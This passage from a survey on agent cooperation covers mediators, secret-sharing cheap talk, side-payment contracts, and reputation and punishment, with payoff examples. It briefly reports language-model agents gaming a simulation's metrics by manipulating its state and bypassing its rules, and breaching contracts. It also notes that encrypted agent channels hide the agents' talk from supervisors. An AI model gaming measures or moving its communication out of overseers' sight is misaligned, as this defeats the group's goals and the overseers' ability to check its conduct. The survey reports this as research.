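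An equilibrium is $(k,t)$-robust if it meets two conditions. First, the $t$ unpredictable agents cannot lower the others' payoffs, whatever they do. Second, no coalition of up to $k$ agents can deviate so that all its members gain, even if the unpredictable agents help and both groups pool their private information. Abraham and colleagues let the colluders talk because talk can break an equilibrium that would otherwise hold. In one of their examples, a player earns 1 for passing, 5 for correctly guessing another player's secret bit and −5 for guessing wrongly. Passing is the best choice unless the player who knows the bit reveals it.

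#### How the agents do it

The main tool is secret sharing, which splits a number so that no small group can read it. The owner of the number 5 can share it among three agents by picking a random line that equals 5 at zero, such as $f(x) = 5 + 3x$, and giving the agents $f(1) = 8$, $f(2) = 11$ and $f(3) = 14$. Any two agents can reconstruct the line and find $f(0) = 5$, but a single agent learns nothing if the arithmetic is done modulo a prime. If the owner uses a curve of degree $m-1$ instead, it takes $m$ shares to recover the number. Agents can also compute with shares. For example, if each agent adds its shares of two secrets, they jointly hold shares of the sum. They can therefore carry out the adviser's whole calculation without anyone seeing the inputs, and then give each agent only its own result.

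The number of agents this takes depends on whether the shares carry checks. To stop $k$ colluders from reading a secret by themselves, $m$ must be greater than $k$. Without checks, $m$ can be at most $n - 2k$, where $n$ is the number of agents, if the group is to recover the secret even when the colluders send false shares. Both conditions can hold only if $n > 3k$. If every share carries a check that exposes most false ones, $m$ can be as high as $n - k$, and $n > 2k$ is enough. A false share then has a small chance of going undetected, so the agents also need a punishment that makes cheating not worth the risk.

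The 2007 paper gives the full set of conditions. The last two columns of the table show the smallest group that meets each condition when one agent may deviate for gain. The first of these columns is for groups with no unpredictable agent, and the second is for groups that also have one.

| Group size | What the agents need besides messages | How well talk replaces the adviser | $k=1, t=0$ | $k=1, t=1$ |
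|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n > 3k+3t$ | Nothing | Exactly, in a limited number of rounds | 4 | 7 |
| $n > 2k+3t$ | A punishment strategy and known payoffs | Exactly, with no fixed limit on rounds | 3 | 6 |
| $n > 2k+2t$ | A way to broadcast to everyone | Approximately | 3 | 5 |
| $n > k+3t$ | Cryptography | Approximately | 2 | 5 |
| $n > k+t$ | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximately | 2 | 3 |

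"Approximately" means that an agent can gain at most some small amount $\epsilon$ by deviating. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted system for establishing which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Abraham and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, which means that when a group is too small for a given condition, the listed tools fail for at least one game, though they may still work for others.

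A punishment strategy is a set of actions that leaves every player worse off than in the intended equilibrium, as long as all but at most $k+t$ players carry it out. In chicken, going straight is one, since it holds the other driver to at most 2 points. Without cryptography, each pair of agents also needs a secure private channel. Abraham and colleagues found that public channels are enough for the protocols that use cryptography. All these results concern games in which all players move once, at the same time.

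#### Withholding the last message

Even if nobody lies, an agent may want to collect the others' shares and withhold its own. When so many agents may collude that the rest cannot recover the result without them, the 2006 paper addresses this by hiding which exchange contains the real result. In each round, the agents exchange shares that encode the real result with probability $q$ and a recognisable blank otherwise, and they learn which only after the exchange. If someone withholds a share, the others stop for good.

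Suppose an agent's payoff is 1 if everyone learns the result, 3 if only that agent does, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding then gives an expected payoff of $3q$, compared with 1 for continuing honestly. The agent has no reason to withhold as long as $q \le 1/3$, which means the exchange lasts at least three rounds on average. To choose $q$, the designer has to know roughly what the agents stand to gain.

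This is also why some of these conversations can't have a fixed maximum length. By the last round, the threat to stop talking no longer deters anyone. Abraham and colleagues proved that no protocol with a fixed limit works in general for groups with more than $2k+3t$ but no more than $3k+3t$ members. They thereby showed that Elchanan Ben-Porath's earlier three-player protocol, which ended after a set number of rounds, could not be correct in general.

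#### Delays and secrecy

The thresholds assume that messages arrive in synchronised rounds, which agents on the internet cannot count on. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* explains that when messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a faulty agent from a slow one. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, found that such delays add $k+t$ to the two exact thresholds, which become $n > 4k+4t$ without a punishment strategy and $n > 3k+4t$ with one. A group with one self-interested deviator and one unpredictable agent would need nine or eight members instead of seven or six. Punishment also requires each agent to leave instructions for what to play if the conversation never ends. The group can return to the original thresholds if it tolerates a small probability of error.

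Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the adviser does not remove the need for trust. The agents now have to trust their channels or the public-key infrastructure. The secrecy also makes the agents harder to supervise. A supervisor could log the private channels without disturbing the equilibrium, provided it never passed the contents on to the agents, but it would learn very little from encrypted messages without the keys.

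The agents still choose their own actions after they talk, however elaborate the protocol. These methods can therefore replace an adviser but not improve on one, and they do not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

### Letting the mediator make the move

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed mediators that act for the agents in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the idea, with a mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate. With the same payoffs as before, the game becomes:

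| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates or defects on its own, A does equally well by delegating or defecting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. It also beats cooperating directly, whatever B does. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent that is certain its partner will defect gets 1 point whether it defects or delegates. For the same reason, it can delegate without trusting its partner.

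When two agents move at once, neither can see the other's choice in time to keep a promise such as "I'll cooperate if you do". A mediator can carry out such a promise because it knows who has delegated before it acts. An agent also cannot pretend to delegate and then defect, since delegating means giving up its move.

More generally, the mediator has a joint strategy for every set of agents that might delegate to it. If everyone delegating is a Nash equilibrium, the result is called a mediated equilibrium. It is strong if no group of agents can gain by deviating together. The mediated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is strong, because any outcome that gives one player more than 2 points leaves the other with 0. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in symmetric games some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff while making it an equilibrium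 for everyone to delegate. The only message such a mediator needs from an agent is its decision to join.

In chicken, too, a mediator that can act for the drivers does better than one that only advises them. If both drivers delegate, it can swerve for both and give them 6 points each, but it must also deter them from staying out. If it always swerved for a driver who delegated alone, the other could go straight and get 7. If it goes straight just one time in seven, the other driver's expected payoff from going straight falls to 6, so staying out gains nothing. Always going straight would be a stronger deterrent, but it would leave the lone delegator with nothing if the other driver went straight too.

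The same choice arises in larger groups. Ivanov and colleagues take a public goods game with three players in which the pool doubles every contribution. If all three contribute, each gains 1 compared with nobody contributing. If two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the free-rider gains 4/3. A mediator that contributes fully whenever at least two players delegate gives the third a reason to stay out. If it contributes only three times out of four when two players delegate, the free-rider's expected gain falls to 1, the same as it would get by joining. The two members then gain only 1/4 each on average. Contributing less often would reduce their gain more than deterrence requires.

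### Mediators for agents that learn

A designer who knows all the payoffs can work out these strategies by hand. In more complicated games, researchers have used optimisation or trained the mediator by reinforcement learning. The agents are also learning, and meanwhile they will often depart from the equilibrium.

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, argued that punishing mediators are impractical. Such a mediator uses the agents that delegate to it to do as much harm as possible to those that don't. This deters agents from staying out once nearly all the others have joined, but that point is hard to reach. If ten agents are experimenting and each delegates half the time, all ten delegate in about one round in a thousand. In nearly all the other rounds, the agents that delegated get lower payoffs because the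 mediator uses them to punish the rest.

Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, does not punish. Each agent submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator first calculates what everyone would get if it did nothing. If at least two agents have delegated, it then looks for actions that raise the delegating agents' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. With $s$ as the submitted actions, $D$ as the set of agents that delegated and $s'$ as the new actions, it solves

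$$\max_{s'} \sum_{i \in D} u_i(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(s') \ge u_i(s) \ \text{ for every } i \in D,$$

while keeping everyone else's action fixed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents submit "defect" and delegate, and the mediator makes both cooperate instead. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any change would leave the defector with fewer points. An agent can therefore submit "defect" as its fallback and still get the benefits of cooperation. In chicken, if two drivers delegate and both submit "straight", the mediator prevents a crash by making both swerve, and they get 6 points each. But if one submits "straight" and the other "swerve", the mediator has to preserve the first driver's 7 points, so agents can also use the action they submit to bargain for a better outcome.

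With two players, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly. McAleer and colleagues also proved that any equilibrium without randomisation in which both players delegate has a total payoff at least as high as that of any equilibrium without randomisation in the game without a mediator. In larger groups, an agent may do better by not delegating and benefiting from what the others arrange.

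The researchers compared the two mediators in simulations with learning agents. In games with random payoffs, the punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator only when there were two players with two actions each, and it fell further behind as players or actions were added. In Cleanup, two agents collect apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river, and each agent chooses at the start whether to delegate for the whole episode. Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time and earned much more than without it, but they never learned to delegate to the punishing one. However, the Pareto mediator in Cleanup did not solve the optimisation problem above. It switched both agents to a cooperative policy trained beforehand, and did nothing if only one agent delegated. The comparison shows that learning agents delegate more readily to a mediator that makes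 a harmless offer than to one that threatens them, but it does not show how a mediator would find a good policy while the agents are still changing.

#### Training the mediator with the agents

Ivanov and colleagues took up that problem two years later by training the mediator alongside the agents. The mediator's reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents that have joined it, and a "naive" mediator maximises only this sum. That was enough in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the agents almost always defected without a mediator. With one, they delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator cooperated for both in about 98% of the cases where both had joined.

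In larger groups, the naive mediator attracts free-riders, so the researchers added two constraints. Agents that join should expect at least as much as they would get by staying out, and agents that stay out should expect no more than they would get by joining. During training, the mediator estimates what each agent would have received had it made the opposite choice. When it picks an action for member $i$ of coalition $C$, it in effect maximises

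$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j \notin C} \lambda'_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reward. The weight $\lambda_i$ grows while agent $i$ would be better off outside, and $\lambda'_j$ grows while agent $j$ gains by staying out. The last term looks like a wish to punish outsiders, but Ivanov and colleagues explain that in practice the members cooperate less often while the coalition is incomplete.

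They also varied the commitment window, the number of steps for which an agent hands over control. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 in round one and 2 in round two, compared with 0 if both defect throughout. When this agent could decide separately in each round, it joined the mediator only about 1% of the time in round one. When it had to commit for both rounds or neither, it joined 99% of the time, because it gained 1 point overall.

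The results for the public goods games show both effects. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

| Game | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 3 agents | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| One round, 10 agents | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| One round, 25 agents | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |
| Ten rounds, 3 agents, choosing every round | 0.019 | 0.145 | 0.478 |
| Ten rounds, 3 agents, choosing once | 0.017 | 0.963 | 0.986 |

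With three agents and one round, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when only two agents had joined, close to the theoretical value of 75%. In the ten-round game, having agents commit once had a larger effect than the constraints, but it also meant they could not leave partway through if the mediator treated them badly.

The researchers chose these small games with known solutions to isolate the incentive problem, and they did not compare their method with others. They left both larger environments and mediators that only give advice for future work. Tewolde and colleagues have since tested delegation on language-model agents.

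### Goals, capture and private information

Agents can refuse to delegate, which limits how badly a mediator can treat them, but refusing can leave them with a low payoff. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second agent has an extra option, "sacrifice", that gives the first agent 5 points and the second none. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points, for a lower total of 4, so the naive mediator learned to choose "sacrifice" for the second agent. That agent stopped delegating, and both agents went back to defecting, for 1 point each.

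The constrained mediator kept both agents on board by cooperating in about 60% of cases and sacrificing the second agent in the remaining 40%.

An even split would raise the total to 4.5 points, the most the constraints allow. The first agent would get 3.5 and the second 1, which is no more than the second gets when both defect. A mediator that maximises the total can thus give one agent the whole gain from cooperation and still keep both willing to join. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because no agent does worse than it would alone, but that is a weak standard of fairness. McAleer and colleagues note that a designer could choose another objective, such as raising the lowest payoff, and the agents may well disagree about which to use.

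Someone who gains control of the mediator can exploit the same gap between what agents get alone and what they could fairly expect. Suppose A bribes the adviser in chicken to tell A to go straight and B to swerve every time. B still does best by obeying, since it gets 2 points by swerving and none by crashing. B therefore can't tell whether the adviser is honest by checking that the advice is worth following. It has no way to detect the bribe in a single encounter, but it could become suspicious over time, because an honest adviser using the scheme with equal probabilities would tell it to swerve ten times in a row less than 2% of the time.

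An acting mediator needs even more trust, because it controls the moves of everyone who has joined. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggested that cryptography might replace the central party here too. Ivanov and colleagues mention this idea but do not pursue it. The Pareto mediator's constraint protects only the agents that delegate, so a mediator that helped competing sellers out of their dilemma would do so at their customers' expense.

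Even an honest mediator cannot always get agents to report their private information truthfully. Abraham and colleagues cite an example from Shoham and Tennenholtz in which several agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to know whether the number of ones is odd. If one agent misreports its number, everyone gets the wrong answer, but only that agent knows to reverse it. An agent that would rather be the only one to know will therefore lie, and no mediator that depends on its report can prevent this.

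McAleer and colleagues tested a milder problem, a mediator that is wrong about what agents want. Their simulated diners chose among 300 restaurants with limited seating, and the mediator estimated their tastes from ratings on the review site Yelp. When those estimates were correct, the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned every table. When the researchers gave large weight to private tastes that the ratings did not capture, the mediator still did better than having no mediator, and much better than the planner, which often sent people to places they disliked. Under the mediator, diners who expected a bad assignment could keep their own booking. But the simulated diners could not distort their ratings to get better tables, as a self-interested agent might learn to do.

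## What do binding contracts add to promises?

An acting mediator enforces a deal by making the agents' moves for them, whereas a contract leaves each agent free to choose but changes the payoffs from its choices. The contract's enforcer only has to see what the agents did and transfer money between them afterwards.

### From a promise to an incentive

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase and his article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In a version of his best-known example, a rancher's cattle trample $100 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops, and a fence would cost $60. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he builds the fence because it is cheaper than paying for the crops. If he is not liable, the farmer can offer him $80 to build it, which leaves both better off. The fence is built either way, and liability only determines who pays for it, provided that the two can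 bargain cheaply and hold each other to the deal. Tewolde and colleagues apply the same reasoning to social dilemmas. When one agent gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate, another agent that benefits can commit to sharing part of the benefit.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Under their contract, an agent that defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5 points. With the payoffs used so far, the game becomes:

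| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant. It earns A half a point more than defection whatever B does, so A does not need to trust B or predict its choice. For a general payment $t$, a lone defector gets $3 - t$ and its partner gets $t$, so cooperation is strictly dominant whenever $t > 1$. If $t = 1$, both agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and all four outcomes are equilibria.

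No money changes hands when both agents cooperate, so a third party can sometimes steer agents for free. In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter who goes for the stag alone loses 1.2 points. If an outsider promises 1.3 points to any hunter left in that position, going for the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both do and the outsider never pays. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such promises, which work for free only when the desired outcome is already an equilibrium.

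### When agents write their own promises

Without an agreement, each agent would have reason to promise less than the contract's 1.5 points. If each separately promises to pay the other 1.5 points for cooperating, the payments cancel when both cooperate, and the payoffs are the same as in the table. But anything over 1 point is enough to make B cooperate, so A can promise 1.01, collect 1.5 from B and finish with 2.49. B can do the same, so their promises shrink towards 1 point, where cooperation is only just an equilibrium.

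Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005) that such promises can leave the agents worse off than having none. They considered agents that all commit at once, with no limit on what they may promise. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a lopsided game of chicken:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
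|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3 points, when A swerves and B goes straight. Suppose A commits to giving B 20 points in exactly that case. A would then get −19 from that outcome, so going straight becomes A's dominant action, and B's best response is to swerve. A gets 2 points instead of 1, B gets nothing, and the total falls to 2. A made the promise to commit itself to going straight, and it never has to give B the 20 points.

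The same trick can undermine cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone defector earns 3.5 points instead of 3, and each agent has promised to pay the other 1.5 points for cooperating, which is just enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. A can replace its promise with one to pay B 2 points whenever A itself cooperates, and 1.1 points if A defects while B cooperates. A has in effect fined itself for cooperating, so B knows that A will defect. B's best reply is still to cooperate, because it then gets 1.1 points instead of 1. A gets 2.4 points, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation.

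### Acceptance and small steps

Tewolde and colleagues cite Yamada (2003) and Geffner and colleagues for two ways out, which are to make agents accept a contract before it takes effect or to build the payments up gradually. A second example from Geffner and colleagues shows why an agent may need protection even from an offer of money. Think of two firms that can keep an old standard or switch to a new one:

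| | B keeps the old | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **A switches** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

B never wants to switch, so both keep the old standard and get nothing. A would gain more than enough from a joint switch to compensate B. But if A can commit without B's consent, it has no reason to offer more than 1 point. With that payment, B gets −2 if both switch, the same as if it held out while A switched. B is then willing to follow A, although it does worse than under the old standard.

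With a right of refusal, B can demand more. A commits to paying B 6 points if both switch. Both agents approve, and they get 4 and 3 points. If A offers anything else, B votes to cancel all payments and they keep the old standard. Geffner and colleagues consider this kind of cancellation unrealistic because it lets one agent void commitments that were meant to bind another.

Their alternative limits how much anyone can commit at once. In each round, every agent may promise further payments of up to a small cap $\delta$ for each outcome. The promises become public and binding, and the agents vote on whether to hold another round. If any agent votes to stop, bargaining ends and they play the game with whatever payments have accumulated. With a cap of 1 point, A promises B one more point in each of six rounds, and the payoffs from switching together go from (10, −3) to (9, −2), then (8, −1),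 and eventually (4, 3).

A would like to stop after the first round, when it stands to gain 9. But B would then keep the old standard, and A would get nothing. B's threat is credible because keeping the old standard is B's best choice as long as A keeps it too. A cannot change B's choice with one last promise, because an agent that switches alone loses 2 points and the cap is 1.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in any finite game with a Nash equilibrium that would survive small changes to the payoffs. For any division of the highest possible total payoff that gives every agent more than it gets in that equilibrium, there is some cap for which the agents can reach that division in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is still an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, so no agent relies on threats it would not carry out.

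The condition on small changes matters because without it, an agent may have no reason to go on bargaining. In one of their examples, both agents get 5 points at the starting equilibrium and could get 6 each elsewhere, but A is indifferent between its equilibrium action and another one. With a single tiny promise, A can make that other action dominant and force an outcome that gives it 9 points and B only 2.

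Agents can reach cooperation even if they can only destroy their own payoff, not transfer it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can commit, a little at a time, to giving up what it would gain by defecting alone. Once a lone defector gets no more than 2 points, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and neither agent has to destroy any payoff if both cooperate. Geffner and colleagues prove that agents can reach any outcome this way if all of them strictly prefer it to the starting equilibrium. But without transfers, they cannot compensate an agent that the best outcome would leave worse off, such as firm B above.

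The step-by-step method needs more rounds as the cap shrinks, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the many possible divisions the agents will choose. Two agents that each insist on a different split could end the bargaining with nothing. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as sharing the gain equally, for agents that fail to agree. They also point out that any agent can stop after the first round, so a bad result cannot be far from what the agents would have got without bargaining.

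### One proposer and a veto

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell avoid competing promises by letting one agent propose a contract that any of the others can veto. If nobody objects, the contract binds them all for the rest of the game; otherwise, they play the original game. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of this work, covers games with many steps, where agents' current actions affect the situation they face later. A contract in such a game moves reward between agents under conditions fixed in advance.

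The main theorem is that if the agents can observe everything and the range of available contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. This is stronger than the result of Geffner and colleagues, who prove that a good equilibrium exists but do not rule out bad ones.

The reason is that the proposer gains from making the total as large as it can. Let $W$ be the total reward under a contract and $d_j$ what agent $j$ expects if it refuses. Every agent other than the proposer must get at least $d_j$, or it will use its veto. The proposer's own reward is whatever remains:

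$$u_{\text{proposer}} = W - \sum_{j} u_j \le W - \sum_{j} d_j,$$

where the sums run over the other agents. The proposer cannot change the $d_j$, so its best contract makes $W$ as large as possible and leaves the others with just enough to accept.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A would therefore not propose the symmetric 1.5-point contract. Suppose A proposes that B pay it 1 point if both cooperate and 3 points if B alone defects, while A pays B 1 point if A alone defects:

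| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is dominant for A, and B's best reply is to cooperate too. B gets 1 point, the same as if it refused the contract and both defected. If B needs a reason to sign, A can offer it an extra hundredth of a point. Together they get the full 4 points, but A takes the whole gain from cooperating.

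The theorem thus guarantees efficiency but not fairness. Drawing the proposer at random would give each agent 2 points on average, but every contract would still be lopsided. If several agents can propose, the scheme can fail. Tewolde and colleagues use a procedure in which every agent proposes a contract, all of them vote, and the winner takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Refusing the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium under those rules, because an agent that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

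#### Teaching agents to use contracts

Contracts are also hard to judge while agents are still learning, because an agent needs to know how everyone will behave under a contract, and even a good one may produce poor results at this stage. Haupt and colleagues prove that a richer range of contracts leads to higher total reward, even when agents see only part of what is happening. But a richer range also gives the agents more to explore. Their training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, borrows from techniques for training a single agent to handle many goals. The agents practise under many contracts before they learn which to propose and accept.

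The researchers tested contracts in single-move games and in longer simulations of traffic, pollution control and the harvesting of a shared resource. Selfish agents generally earned more in total with contracts than without. Most of the results are plotted, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The designers also had to decide what the contracts could refer to. In a pollution game, a contract that pays for cleaning is useful only because someone has already recognised that the group does too little cleaning.

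### What a contract leaves out

Contracts between people rarely cover everything that matters, because the parties cannot foresee every situation or prove every fact to a court. Economists call such contracts incomplete. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), Huang and colleagues proved in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026) that when AI agents' contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can eliminate the gap between what self-interested agents achieve in equilibrium and the best the group could do. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can close this gap.

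Suppose two agents can each deliver on time and do careful work for the other. An agent loses 1 point for each of these it does, and its partner gains 2. The enforcer can check the delivery date but cannot judge the quality. A contract can make both agents deliver on time, which earns each of them 1 point. Careful work would earn each another point if both did it, but no payment can depend on it, so a selfish agent won't do it.

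Now suppose an agent values each point its partner gains at $w$ points of its own. Careful work loses the agent 1 point and gains its partner 2, so the agent does it whenever $w$ is greater than 1/2. The agent can therefore value its partner's points less than its own and still work carefully, while the contract still covers whatever the enforcer can check.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Haupt and colleagues, which assumes that agents can observe everything and that contracts can cover all that matters. It shows what happens when those assumptions fail, as they usually will outside a simulation. The result is harder to turn into a policy, because Huang and colleagues made their agents prosocial by instructing them to maximise the group's welfare, and a designer cannot do this to other people's agents. This limitation matters less if contracts already cover most of what is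 at stake.

### What enforcement needs

**Observable actions.** The 1.5-point contract leaves little room for error. Suppose the enforcer makes any agent it finds guilty of defecting pay $t$ to the other. It catches a defector with probability $q$ and wrongly blames a cooperator with probability $f$. Defecting gains an agent 1 point and raises its expected payment by $(q - f)t$, so cooperation pays only if

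$$(q - f)\,t > 1.$$

With a payment of 1.5 points and no false accusations, the enforcer has to catch more than two thirds of defections. If it also falsely accuses one cooperator in ten, it has to catch about 77%. A payment of 5 points would lower that threshold to 30%, but honest agents would then risk losing 5 points to a false accusation, and some might refuse to sign. Even a substantial penalty may not be enough with real agents. In Ng and Shen's simulated marketplace, language-model traders breached 21.3% of the contracts that came due.

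**Transferable value.** The calculations above assume that a point taken from one agent is worth a point to the other. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014), which analyses deals that combine a joint plan with a payment, explicitly assumes that outcomes have a dollar value and that both players value dollars equally. Tewolde and colleagues note that this assumption often fails, for example when the item to be transferred has sentimental value only to its owner.

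Suppose half the payment is lost in transfer, so a lone defector still pays 1.5 points but its partner receives only 0.75. If its partner cooperates, an agent still does better by cooperating, which gives it 2 points instead of 1.5. But if its partner defects, it now does better by defecting too, which gives it 1 point instead of 0.75. Mutual defection is again an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation, so the agents are in a stag hunt, where talk may help. A payment that loses value in transfer can therefore still be useful, but it no longer removes the need for trust.

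**The enforcer must be able to collect and must know the terms.** An agent with only 1 point cannot credibly owe 1.5, so the enforcer needs a deposit in advance or some hold over the agent's owner. The enforcer also has to know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats this as a basic problem for language-model agents, which may reach a deal over many messages that an outsider would have to interpret. Its solution is a separate document that all the agents can inspect and sign, written in anything from formal terms to ordinary language. A program can apply formal terms without judging what anyone meant, but it will also apply any mistakes in them. Ordinary language can cover situations that nobody spelled out, but it needs an interpreter that both sides trust. The agents also need to be able to write good terms, and those in the study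 did this poorly when their positions were unequal.

**Terms that agents cannot game.** A contract rewards whatever the enforcer measures. If it pays an agent for each piece of litter removed from a river, the agent may earn more by throwing litter in and taking it out again. Ng and Shen cite work by Gallego (2026) in which language models wrote strategies for social dilemmas and exploited how the measures were defined, without improving the group's welfare. Some strategies manipulated the state of the simulation, and others bypassed its rules. The power to veto a contract gives an agent limited protection against such terms, because the agent may not see the loophole that its partner has found.

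## Do reputation, punishment and self-made rules keep agents cooperating?

A contract works only if someone can write its terms in advance and collect the penalty for breaking them. Agents that expect to meet again can sometimes cooperate without a contract, because each can punish a defection by refusing to cooperate later. Where that threat is too weak, a group can keep a public record of conduct, let members fine each other, or make its own rules.

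### Answering a partner in kind

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. Suppose that two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far, that the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and that both play grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. An agent that keeps cooperating expects

$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}.$$

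An agent that defects now gets 3 points in this round and 1 in every later round, so it expects $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is the better choice if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

At exactly 1/2, the agents expect one more round on average, so the point gained by defecting now equals the point lost later. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the lone defector's payoff and the payoff from mutual defection.

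The agents must also not know when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because no punishment can follow. Defecting in the second-to-last round then has no consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Grim trigger is also unforgiving. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, a pair's cooperation lasts only about 50 rounds on average before it ends permanently. Tit for tat is a milder strategy that copies the partner's last move. An agent that defects on it once and then returns to cooperating gets 3 points and then 0, instead of 2 and 2, so the threat of retaliation again works if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. But after an accident, two agents playing tit for tat take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them.

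Groups can use the same threat. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, a free-rider gains half a unit now and loses half a unit in each later round if the others stop contributing, so the threshold is again 1/2. But under this threat, one player's mistake is enough to make everyone stop contributing.

### Reputation among strangers

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can rely on indirect reciprocity, in which third parties reward or punish an agent for how it treated others. Suppose an agent meets a new partner in every round. Each partner cooperates unless it knows that the agent has defected before, which it finds out with probability $q$. A defector then gets 1 point from partners who recognise it and 3 from those who do not, or $3 - 2q$ on average. Cooperation is the better choice if

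$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta(3-2q)}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \delta q \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

If an agent has an 80% chance of staying in the market for another round, its partners must recognise a past defector at least 62.5% of the time for cooperation to last. With perfect records, which identify every past defector ($q = 1$), strangers can sustain cooperation as easily as a fixed pair.

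The record also has to distinguish punishment from cheating. If it lists only who defected, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat looks like a cheat itself, and partners will hesitate to punish anyone. Agents that can easily open new accounts can also discard a bad record. Partners can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but this hurts honest ones too.

### Who pays for punishment?

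Withholding cooperation in a group hurts every member, not just the free-rider, so many experiments let members spend some of their own payoff to reduce that of a specific member. Suppose that in the three-player game, each unit a member spends on punishment takes 3 units from its target. Free-riding gains half a unit, so a fine slightly above that is enough to deter it, and the punisher has to spend only about 0.17 units to impose it. If the free-rider contributes from then on, each of the other members gains half a unit in every later round.

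Either of the two contributors would therefore pay for the fine if the other did not, but each would rather leave it to the other. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which punishment benefits the whole group but the punisher pays for it. In a single round, a selfish member would not pay, because a fine cannot change contributions that have already been made. Making rules creates the same problem, since everyone benefits from a good rule whether or not they helped to write it.

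### People sharing a commons

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether people would bear these costs by comparing talk, fines, and talk followed by fines. In every round, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a common pool whose return fell as the group invested more. In equilibrium, each player puts 8 tokens into the pool, for a total of 64, although the group would earn most with a total of 36. The equilibrium yields only about 40% of the highest possible gain.

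Players with 25 tokens per round could overuse the pool much more than players with 10. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the following results for the 25-token version, including those from a later experiment in which groups could choose their own rules.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum gain (%) | After subtracting fees and fines (%) |
|---|---|---|
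| Neither talk nor fine | −3 | – |
| Fine each other | 39 | No improvement left |
| Talk before every round | 62 | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85 | 69 |
| Agree on a joint plan and their own fines | 93 | 90 |
| Same opportunity, but no agreement | 56 | – |

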